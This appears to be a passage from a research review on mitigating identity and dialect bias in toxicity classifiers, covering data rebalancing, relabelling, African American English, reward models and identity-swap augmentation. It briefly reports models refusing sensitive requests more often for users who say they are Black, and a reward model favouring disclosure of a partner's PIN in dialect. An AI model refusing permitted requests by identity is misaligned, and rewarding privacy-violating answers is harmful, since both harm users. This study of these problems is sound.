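Balancing gender overall barely changed the gap, because the dataset already had similar numbers of men and women and the imbalance was within occupations. Weighting every combination of gender and occupation equally cut the gap by more than half but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. Han and colleagues prefer deleting biographies until each occupation has equal numbers of men and women, which lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Whether that is the better trade-off depends on how the classifier will be used.

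Balancing only the labels can lower a classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments and measured its accuracy on whichever combination of label and identity it handled worst. Without balancing, this was 61.3%. Balancing the combinations of label and identity, by either weighting or deleting examples, raised it to about 72%. But deleting harmless comments until the two labels were equally common lowered it to 51.2%.

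One reason may be that, by their counts, about 61% of the remaining comments that mention an identity would be toxic after that deletion, compared with 40% of the others. Mentioning an identity would then be a stronger sign that a comment is toxic than it was before. This can't be the whole explanation, because reaching the same label balance by weighting raised the worst accuracy to 67.5%.

### Weighting in large networks

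Weighting can also lose its effect in a network with enough parameters to fit every training example almost perfectly, because the loss on each example is then close to zero and multiplying it by a weight changes little. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that larger networks made more errors on the worst-served group when examples were weighted, but fewer when examples were deleted instead. Those experiments used images and synthetic data.

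On Civil Comments, Idrissi and colleagues found no real difference between the two methods when they stopped training at the best point. They recommend trying deletion first because it speeds up training and its results depend less on when training stops.

They also found that identity labels matter most in the validation data, the examples a developer uses to choose between versions of a model. When they chose versions by average accuracy instead of accuracy on the worst group, the worst group's accuracy was 10 to 24 points lower, depending on the method, averaged over four datasets. A developer who can label identities in only a few thousand comments should probably start with the validation set.

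### Removing examples that are too easy

All of these methods require developers to know which groups to balance. Another approach deletes examples that a model classifies too easily, on the theory that it gets them right by relying on shortcuts such as identity words. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of this idea with RoBERTa, an improved variant of BERT, on 86,000 tweets.

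AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data and deletes the examples that most of them get right. DataMaps tracks how confident a model is in each example's correct label during training. Examples are easy if confidence stays high, hard if it stays low, and ambiguous if it fluctuates. The researchers kept a third of the tweets each time and compared the results with those from a random third.

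| Training tweets | Accuracy | False positive rate for tweets with neutral identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.2% | 10.2% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% |
| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 94.3% | 7.4% |
| Hard third | 94.5% | 6.3% |
| Easy third | 94.0% | 5.9% |

Training on the hard third reduced false positives without hurting accuracy. Training on the easy third did just as well on false positives, even though identity terms were more strongly linked to toxic labels there than in the full dataset, but that model was worse at classifying tweets with identity terms overall. Zhou and colleagues conclude that weakening an association in the data doesn't necessarily make the model less biased. Training on the hard third barely helped with swear words, as the model still flagged 62% of the harmless tweets containing them, compared with 65% originally.

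Filtering also can't separate hard examples from mislabelled ones, because a model usually has low confidence in wrong labels too. The researchers found many labelling errors in their test tweets, and they found that correcting labels reduced dialect bias more than filtering did.

### Biases that balancing misses

Adding text and instance weighting both depend on a list of identity terms. If a slang word for a group isn't on the list, it keeps its old association with abuse, and a template test built from the same list won't reveal this. Listed terms can also remain a problem if they are rare. After rebalancing, Reichert and colleagues' model still flagged tweets in which members of Congress wished Muslims a happy Ramadan or marked the Transgender Day of Visibility. The researchers blame the small number of training examples about religion and sexuality.

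Balancing one attribute also leaves others skewed, and balancing each attribute separately can leave their combinations skewed. Suppose a training set has 1,000 comments about women and 1,000 about Black people, and 10% of each group's comments are toxic. If 100 comments are about Black women and so belong to both groups, 40 of those 100 could still be toxic. Balancing every combination solves this in principle, but as Han and colleagues note, k attributes with two values each produce 2^k combinations. Ten attributes would produce 1,024, many with hardly any examples.

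In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to identify which groups a biased text targets. They combined twelve datasets and weighted the training loss to compensate for imbalances between nine attributes, such as gender, race and disability. The models performed well overall, but gaps between attributes persisted, and performance was consistently weaker on texts that target several attributes at once.

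An alternative to rebalancing the data is to stop the classifier from using identity information. Han and colleagues tested a method called INLP, which repeatedly finds and removes the directions in a text's vector that reveal a person's group. On the biographies, it reduced the gender gap from 16.0 to 6.7 points, but accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 70.5%. On a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, accuracy fell by 3 points and the gap between two dialects of English grew from 31.0 to 33.8. That increase is within the variation between runs, so INLP may not have made the gap worse, but it clearly didn't help. Han and colleagues add that later work got better results from INLP with more tuning.

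They had more success on the tweets with the opposite approach, giving the model the group as an input. The gap rose to 65.2 points with unbalanced data but fell to 13.8 with balanced data, compared with 21.5 for balancing alone. This approach requires a group label for each text's author, which websites seldom have.

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2022), in *Utilizing Subjectivity Level to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxic Comments Classification*, also argue against ignoring identity terms, because readers need them to understand whom a comment is about. Their version of BERT, which factors in how subjective a comment is when it contains an identity term, produced fewer false positives than ordinary BERT.

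### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The early results come from small networks. Dixon and colleagues used a three-layer convolutional network. Zhang and colleagues used the same network for the Wikipedia data and a single-layer network for their other data. Newer experiments use pretrained models, but these are still much smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, tested balanced data on a larger scale. They first showed that Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, performs unevenly across groups. Its F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that are flagged, ranged from 63.5% for texts about straight people to 92.8% for texts about Christians. They then fine-tuned models on 67,000 generated examples balanced across 34 groups. The average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model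 from Meta, rose from 70.7% to 78.4% on four other datasets.

For groups that classifiers handle badly, training on examples about all 34 groups worked better than training on examples about the one group alone. This is a reason not to fix one identity term at a time. But a model with a higher average F1 may still wrongly flag harmless texts about some groups more often than others.

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) looked more closely at harmless comments. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments, weighting them to make every combination of label and identity count equally. The BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless comments about a group get toxicity scores that are too high, improved for all eight groups, rising from 0.80 to 0.92 for gay people. The overall AUC fell slightly,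 from 0.940 to 0.926, and toxic comments about several groups now tended to score too low.

The weights also made the scores less reliable as probabilities. In a well-calibrated classifier, for example, 70% of the comments that score 0.7 are toxic. For comments mentioning white people, the average gap between the score and the actual share of toxic comments rose from 0.09 to 0.26. This may be partly because equal weighting makes toxic comments count for far more than their real share of 8%.

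Most harmless comments about gay people got lower scores than before, but 4.3% now scored above 0.99, up from none. A site that automatically deletes only comments above 0.99 would therefore start deleting some harmless comments about gay people. Judging by the percentages, this was only four comments in the test set, so the exact rate is uncertain. But the same thing happened with comments about white people (3.8%) and Muslims (2.5%).

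## Correcting biased labels, and the case of dialect

Rebalancing changes how often a word appears with each label, but it doesn't correct the labels. If labellers misread the way a group writes, their mistakes stay in the training data no matter how a developer weights it.

The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Many Black Americans speak it, as do some other people. Perspective once gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. To AAE speakers, the second sentence is a harmless way of saying the first. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, where they looked for the source of such errors in the labels.

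### Dialect and toxicity labels

Sap and colleagues examined two sets of tweets labelled by crowd workers. The roughly 25,000 Davidson tweets are labelled hate speech, offensive or neither, and the roughly 100,000 Founta tweets are labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Neither set records dialect, so the researchers estimated it with an existing model, which gives the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE) and the probability that it is in "white-aligned" English. The model had learned which words are typical of each from 60 million tweets, their locations and census data.

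The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labeled toxic. Resemblance to AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson tweets and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta tweets. The researchers then trained a neural network on each set. For each category, the table shows the share of tweets with a different label that the network wrongly put in that category.

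| Training tweets | Wrongly classified as | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

So the classifiers were too strict with AAE and too lenient with white-aligned English. This does not show in overall accuracy, which on the Davidson tweets was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). The reason is probably that most of the AAE tweets there are labelled "offensive", so a classifier that calls nearly all of them offensive is nearly always right. The table may understate the problem, since it counts the labellers' own mistakes as correct.

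The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets also showed this bias on tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. On average, it gave tweets by African American authors a 20.0% probability of being "offensive", compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets, including the two above. They trained a logistic regression on each set and used no embeddings, so any bias had to come from the labelled tweets. They then ran each classifier on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly write in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly write in white-aligned English.

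| Training tweets | Category | AAE tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

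Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled the Waseem tweets, yet the classifier trained on them still flagged twice the share of AAE tweets as sexist. Expertise in the subject doesn't seem to guarantee fair labels. Bias may also come from how the tweets were collected. All five datasets drew on searches for lists of suspect words, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that some of those words are common in AAE, which would over-represent the dialect among the tweets that labellers found offensive.

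### Dialect or swear words

The millions of tweets in that second test had no toxicity labels, so the gaps could reflect differences in what people write about or how often they swear, instead of a reaction to dialect.

To check, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contain the same word. One such word was the n-word spelled with a final "a", which many Black people use among themselves. It appeared in about 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets with this word, most gaps shrank and some reversed. The Founta classifier labeled 91% of the AAE tweets hateful, against 93% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets with "bitch", however, it labeled 7.4% of the AAE tweets hateful and only 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

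Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, fine-tuned one BERT model on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. The share of these tweets that the Davidson model classified as offensive fell from 96% to 64%, and the share that the Founta model classified as abusive or hateful fell from 96% to 57%. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

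Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues picked out tweets with typical AAE constructions, such as "he be working" or double negatives. The Davidson model flagged between 25% and 29% of them as offensive, depending on the construction, compared with 28% of all the AAE tweets. This comparison includes only AAE tweets, so it can't show how the model would treat the same sentences in mainstream grammar.

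Much of the gap does come from swear words, but this doesn't show that the classifiers are unbiased. In AAE, "ass" can be a mere intensifier, so a classifier that labels it as abuse is misreading the dialect. The objection is stronger against estimates of the bias's size, because the dialect estimator also relies on words. If it counts swear words as signs of AAE, the tweets it selects will contain more of them. A better test compares two versions of the same text, as in the recent work on language models described below.

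### What labellers' beliefs predict

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked whether people's beliefs predict how they label text. In the first of two studies, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, then answered questions about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swear words.

The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they rated the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Their scores account for about a third of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation). A dataset labelled mainly by people with high scores would teach a classifier to miss attacks on Black people.

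People with more racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No attitude significantly predicted how offensive people found these posts. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained swear words. Conservative participants rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist, but the link with racist beliefs was not quite statistically significant. The paper's abstract states that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, but the evidence for this is rather weak.

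### Better instructions and context

The remedy that takes the least work is to tell labellers more about what they are reading. Sap and colleagues tested this on 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. The control group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table shows how labellers answered when asked whether an AAE tweet could be offensive to anyone.

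| Labellers saw | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

With "yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average answer fell from 0.55 to 0.44 both for labellers told the tweet's dialect and for those told the author's likely race. When labellers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, the average fell from 0.33 to 0.25 for those told the author's likely race, but knowing the dialect made no significant difference. Topic and swear words can't explain these results, because every group rated the same tweets.

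But besides giving a fact about the author, the instructions told labellers that certain words, including the "-ass" suffix, are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The experiment can't separate the effect of this explanation of the words from the effect of knowing about the author. About three quarters of the labellers were white, and some may have answered more mildly to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 46% false positive rate would fall with better instructions.

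### A more varied pool of labellers

Hiring more Black labellers may not correct the biased labels on AAE posts. In the first study in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts, although only about 80 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Views of AAE also vary among Black people. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.

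Knowledge of the dialect is probably a better criterion for choosing annotators than race. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts. Annotators' location may matter too. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta tweets were in Venezuela, and nobody checked whether this affected the labels.

### Keeping disagreement

A varied pool of labellers does little good if a majority vote then discards the minority's judgement. If one labeller in five knows AAE and each tweet gets five labellers at random, those who know the dialect will be the majority for only about 6% of tweets.

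One alternative is to train on the share of labellers who called a text toxic. If that share is q and the classifier's score is f, the cross-entropy loss becomes

loss = −[q ln(f) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)]

This loss is lowest when f = q. If three of five labellers find a tweet toxic, training on the majority vote pushes its score towards 1, but this loss pushes it towards 0.6. A site that deletes only posts scoring above 0.8 would then leave the tweet up. The method can't correct a misreading that nearly all labellers share. If all five misread a greeting as toxic, q is still 1.

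Another option is to predict each labeller's or group's labels separately. A site could then follow AAE speakers' judgement on AAE posts. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends modelling the variation in labels in these ways, and argues that majority votes are inadequate for a judgement as subjective as toxicity. It does not test whether this reduces dialect bias.

### Automatic relabelling

Relabelling a large dataset by hand is expensive, so Zhou and colleagues tried to correct labels automatically. They first tested whether methods that leave the labels unchanged could remove the bias. One method trains two models together. The first receives only a suspect cue, such as the number of swear words or the estimated dialect, and the second receives the whole tweet. Since the first model already accounts for whatever the cue predicts, the second learns mainly from other features of the tweet.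 Developers discard the first model after training.

This worked far better on words than on dialect. With swear words as the cue, the false positive rate for tweets containing them fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, although overall accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%. With dialect as the cue, the false positive rate for AAE tweets fell only from 16.8% to 16.1%.

To relabel the tweets, they gave the language model GPT-3 four examples of AAE sentences with white-aligned versions and had it translate the AAE tweets. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%.

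The table compares the results with those of the data filters described in the previous section. The last three columns come from tweets whose authors had stated their race.

| Training data or method | False positive rate, AAE tweets | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Trained against dialect cue | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
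| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 5.4 |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 7.8 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Relabelling did best on both measures, even though it changed few labels. Training on the hard third did almost as well on the false positive rate but left the gap between authors almost as large as before. A developer who checked only the false positive rate would have overrated this method.

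More than two thirds of the gap remained after relabelling, and some of the new labels are wrong. The researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 84% on average, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 tweets really were toxic. They describe the method as a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice, because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE and can add toxic language to a translation. They would prefer human translations.

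Mistakes of this kind also harm AAE speakers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it. Harris and colleagues give the example of Black women and Black LGBT people, who are harassed by people both inside and outside the Black community.

### Why identity swaps don't help

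Swapping identity terms can't correct these labels. Suppose "I saw his ass yesterday" is labeled "toxic" in the training set. A program that replaces "his" with "her" and keeps the label adds a second harmless sentence labeled "toxic". Many other AAE tweets contain no identity term, so the program would leave them unchanged.

For dialect, the equivalent of swapping group names is translating a text from one dialect to the other and giving both versions the same label. Zhou and colleagues note that this makes sense because a good translation keeps the meaning, whereas replacing one group's name with another's changes what the sentence says. Somebody still has to decide which label is right. If a developer copies the label from the AAE version, the classifier may learn to flag the mainstream version too.

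### Dialect in large language models

Large language models are trained on far more text than the classifiers of 2019 were, but they still respond differently to AAE. Filters that remove AAE from pretraining text may be one reason. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models whose weights anyone can download, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, mainly on 17,479 AAE tweets and Gemini's translations of them into standard English. All six models were more likely to continue the start of an AAE tweet in standard English than in AAE. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

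Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly. Harris and colleagues, by contrast, found that grammar hardly affects hate-speech labels, but their task was different, and only the newer experiment compares each AAE sentence with a standard English version.

Dialect can also affect how models rate the writer. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji with ten open-weight models. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties of English, and measured how strongly each model linked the writer, as a potential tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "reliable" or "shady". Comparing only AAE with standard American English can't separate a reaction to race from a reaction to low prestige, so they also included Nigerian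 Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

A dialect doesn't always make a model stricter. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open-weight models requests about sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. When the instruction was in AAE and didn't mention race, they almost never refused, but their answers were more negative in tone. This suggests that safety training made the models respond to explicit identity words but not to dialect. But every AAE request used the same invented sentence, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the result may not hold for AAE as people really write it.

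### Dialect in reward models

Labellers also influence chatbots through reward models. Developers ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, and train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If the labellers dislike a dialect, or the examples contain little of it, the reward model can learn a bias against that dialect and pass it on to the chatbot.

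Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE with a program that applies fixed grammar and spelling rules. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When someone asked in mainstream English for their partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234", but it scored "1234" higher in the AAE version.

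The models also gave lower scores to the AAE versions of answers. This result is less certain, because the translations can look odd. AAE speakers rated the naturalness of the spelling changes at only 3 out of 5, and one translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload". On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so this test isn't conclusive either.

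When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models preferred an answer in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what users want, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### Language models as labellers

Developers can have a language model instead of people label their training data. This saves money, but it may only replace the labellers' bias with the model's. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six models labelled each tweet and its translation as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

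Some of those differences could come from translations that changed the meaning. To check, the researchers translated the standard version back into AAE. They kept only the tweets whose two AAE versions got the same label and whose second version sounded natural to native speakers. For Gemma 3, the share of differing labels fell only from 15% to 13%, so faulty translation explains little of its inconsistency. These figures count any change of label, though, so they don't show that AAE versions were more often labelled negative.

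Sabadin and colleagues cite research in 28 languages in which language models had difficulty recognising harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions. They also tested five open systems, including two recent multilingual moderation models, on hateful sentences and similar but harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker. They didn't test dialects of English, but telling reclaimed slurs and friendly insults from abuse also requires context.

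Before using a model to label data, a developer could have it label AAE texts and careful translations of them into mainstream English, and ask AAE speakers to label a sample. If the model labels a text and its translation differently, it is inconsistent, and the speakers' labels show which of its labels is wrong.

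## Adding identity-swapped copies of training examples

Identity-swap augmentation suits datasets whose labels are mostly right but in which some groups appear mainly in toxic examples. A program copies each training example that mentions a group, swaps the identity terms and keeps the label. Researchers usually call this counterfactual data augmentation, or CDA. It is cheap because the developer needs no new comments or raters.

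### The procedure

1. Set the test data aside. If a test comment has a swapped copy in the training set, the classifier will find it too easy.
2. Build a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "uncle" and "aunt". For religion and other attributes with more than two groups, list all the terms that can replace one another.
3. Find every training example that contains a listed term.
4. Copy the example and exchange all the terms in one pass. A program that first changed every "he" to "she" and then every "she" to "he" would end up with no "she" at all.
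5. Repair the grammar.
6. Give the copy the same label as the original, and train on both.

In an easy case, "My uncle said he loved the film" becomes "My aunt said she loved the film," which is just as harmless. When a classifier is trained on both versions of every such sentence, treating "uncle" and "aunt" differently does not help it classify them.

Swapping gives both words in a pair the same share of toxic examples, but that share can still be high. Based on word frequencies in the Wikipedia comments, about 256 training comments contain "homosexual", and 98 of them (38%) are toxic. About 38 contain "heterosexual", and two of them (6%) are toxic. After swapping, each word appears in about 294 comments, and 100 of them (34%) are toxic. "Homosexual" is then almost as strong a sign of abuse as before, and "heterosexual" is a much stronger one.

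Copying only the harmless comments would still leave 34% of the comments with "homosexual" toxic, because the dataset has just 36 harmless comments with "heterosexual" to convert. To bring that share down to the overall 10%, a developer also has to add harmless text or change the weights.

### Sentences that break

Swapping "her" is ambiguous because it can correspond to either "his" or "him". *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "her teacher was proud of her", which should become "his teacher was proud of him". A list that pairs "her" only with "his" would produce "his teacher was proud of his". A part-of-speech tagger, which marks the grammatical role of each word, usually solves this problem.

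Swapping can also introduce factual errors, which are harder to repair. "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" becomes "Marie Curie was the first man to win a Nobel Prize", which is false. This does little damage to a toxicity classifier, because the copy is still correctly labeled as harmless. But a classifier that detects false claims would learn from a wrong label, because the copy would still be labeled true.

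With an asymmetric pair, the copy's label is wrong even for a toxicity classifier. If raters marked "That's so gay" as toxic, the program adds "That's so straight" with the same label. The copy is grammatical, so a grammar check won't catch the error.

The word list can also introduce bias. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as a word for men, although it has become neutral. Pairs also leave out non-binary people, and words such as "breastfeed" have no counterpart. For their own lists, Görge and colleagues had GPT-4.1 propose words and had a person delete the unsuitable ones, including "manager".

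### Names

If a program swaps gendered words but not names, "Elizabeth" becomes a "he" and a "king". Lu and colleagues, who proposed identity-swap augmentation in 2018, avoided this by leaving a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person. But then the copy of a text about Tom, a "successful and powerful executive", still uses "he". The dataset now contains this association between men and power twice, which can strengthen the stereotype.

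Replacing names with placeholders doesn't help much either. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes that texts in actual use contain real names, so the associations with gender are still there when the model processes those texts.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from United States Social Security records and paired them by how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one gender. If "Taylor" were paired with "John", a man called Taylor would become a man called John, and the gender would stay the same. If "James" were paired with the rare "Sybil", "Sybil" would appear mostly in sentences written about men and would become a new sign that a sentence is about a man. An algorithm finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance on both criteria. Another program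 checks that a word like "Rose" or "Mark" is used as a name in the sentence.

In word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the WEAT effect size for gender and arts versus mathematics was 1.64. Swapping only words such as "he" and "she" in the training text reduced it to 1.58, and swapping names as well reduced it to 1.06. The experiment did not test the swaps on a biased classifier.

### Languages with grammatical gender

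In many languages, changing a noun's gender means changing the words around it. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" is Spanish for "The German engineer is very skilled". If the engineer is a woman, the sentence becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", with four of its six words changed.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated this. Their program analyses a sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words have to agree with it, and generates the new forms. They checked the results against sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. The program found 74% of the other words that needed a new gender in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, compared with 51% and 40% for a simple set of grammar rules.

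It still missed a quarter or more of them. For example, it has trouble with "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and writer") because it doesn't link both nouns to the same person. But swapping without this repair is worse. A language model trained on Spanish text swapped that way assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" than to the correct "El ingeniero bueno".

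### Equal errors that stay frequent

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) ran an early test of swapping on a classifier. They used about 18,000 tweets from the Waseem and Hovy data, a third of them labelled sexist. Classifiers trained on these tweets were biased against words for women.

The bias test uses 576 pairs of template sentences written to differ only in gender. Since each template appears once for men and once for women, the equality difference here is the gap between the two groups' error rates.

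They tried three remedies, alone and combined. The first was gender swapping. The second was to start from debiased embeddings, word vectors from which other researchers had removed much of the gender information. The third was to train the network on 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general before training it on the sexist tweets. The table shows the results for a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a text word by word.

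| Remedy | AUC on ordinary tweets | AUC on template sentences | False negative equality difference | False positive equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| Swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Swapping and debiased embeddings | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| Abuse data first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
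| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |

Combining swapping with debiased embeddings cut the two equality differences by 98% and 89%, while AUC on ordinary tweets fell only from 0.887 to 0.873. Most of the reduction came from swapping, and the debiased embeddings hardly helped on their own.

However, the classifier still made errors very often, though almost equally for men and women. Its AUC on the template sentences was only 0.667, meaning that a harmful sentence scored higher than a harmless one about two times in three. If the scores of harmful and harmless sentences follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that misclassifies both kinds at the same rate gets about 38% of each wrong.

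Part of the problem may be that the tweets are labeled only for sexism, whereas the templates test for any kind of abuse, with words such as "disgusting" and "stupid". That would explain why training on the abuse data first raised the template AUC so much. Classifiers that Park and colleagues trained only on the 60,000 abuse tweets did better still. Without any remedy, these classifiers had equality differences of at most 0.045, and with pretrained embeddings they ranked the template sentences almost perfectly. A developer who can get a broader dataset may gain more from it than from swapping.

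The effect also depends on the network. Swapping alone cut the false negative and false positive equality differences by about 85% each for the GRU, but by 46% and 60%, respectively, for a convolutional network.

### Masking the terms or penalising differences

Garg and colleagues compared augmentation with two other ways of making a classifier treat identity terms alike. They trained convolutional networks on the Wikipedia comments and tried each method with 35 identity terms.

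Masking, also called blindness, replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder. The placeholder shows that a comment mentions an identity but not which one, so swapping one listed term for another can't change the classifier's score.

The other method leaves the text alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = sum over x of J(f(x), y) + λ × sum over x of [average over x′ in Φ(x) of |g(x) − g(x′)|]

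J is the ordinary loss for a text x with label y, Φ(x) is the set of swapped versions of x, and g is the logit. The penalty is the average difference in logits between a text and its swapped versions, and λ sets its weight. To save computing time, the researchers drew only one random swapped version of each text during training. They call the method counterfactual logit pairing.

The table gives the fairness gap for harmless texts, which is the average change in score when one identity term replaces another. It also gives the average difference in error rates between pairs of identity terms, in percentage points.

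| Method | Gap, forum comments | Gap, template sentences | Gap, terms held out of training | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.091 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.087 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.078 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.084 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
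| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

Augmentation was the least effective method, reducing the gap on forum comments by only 9% and increasing it on the template sentences. The only reason Garg and colleagues offer is that the penalty explicitly trains the classifier to give similar scores, whereas augmentation doesn't.

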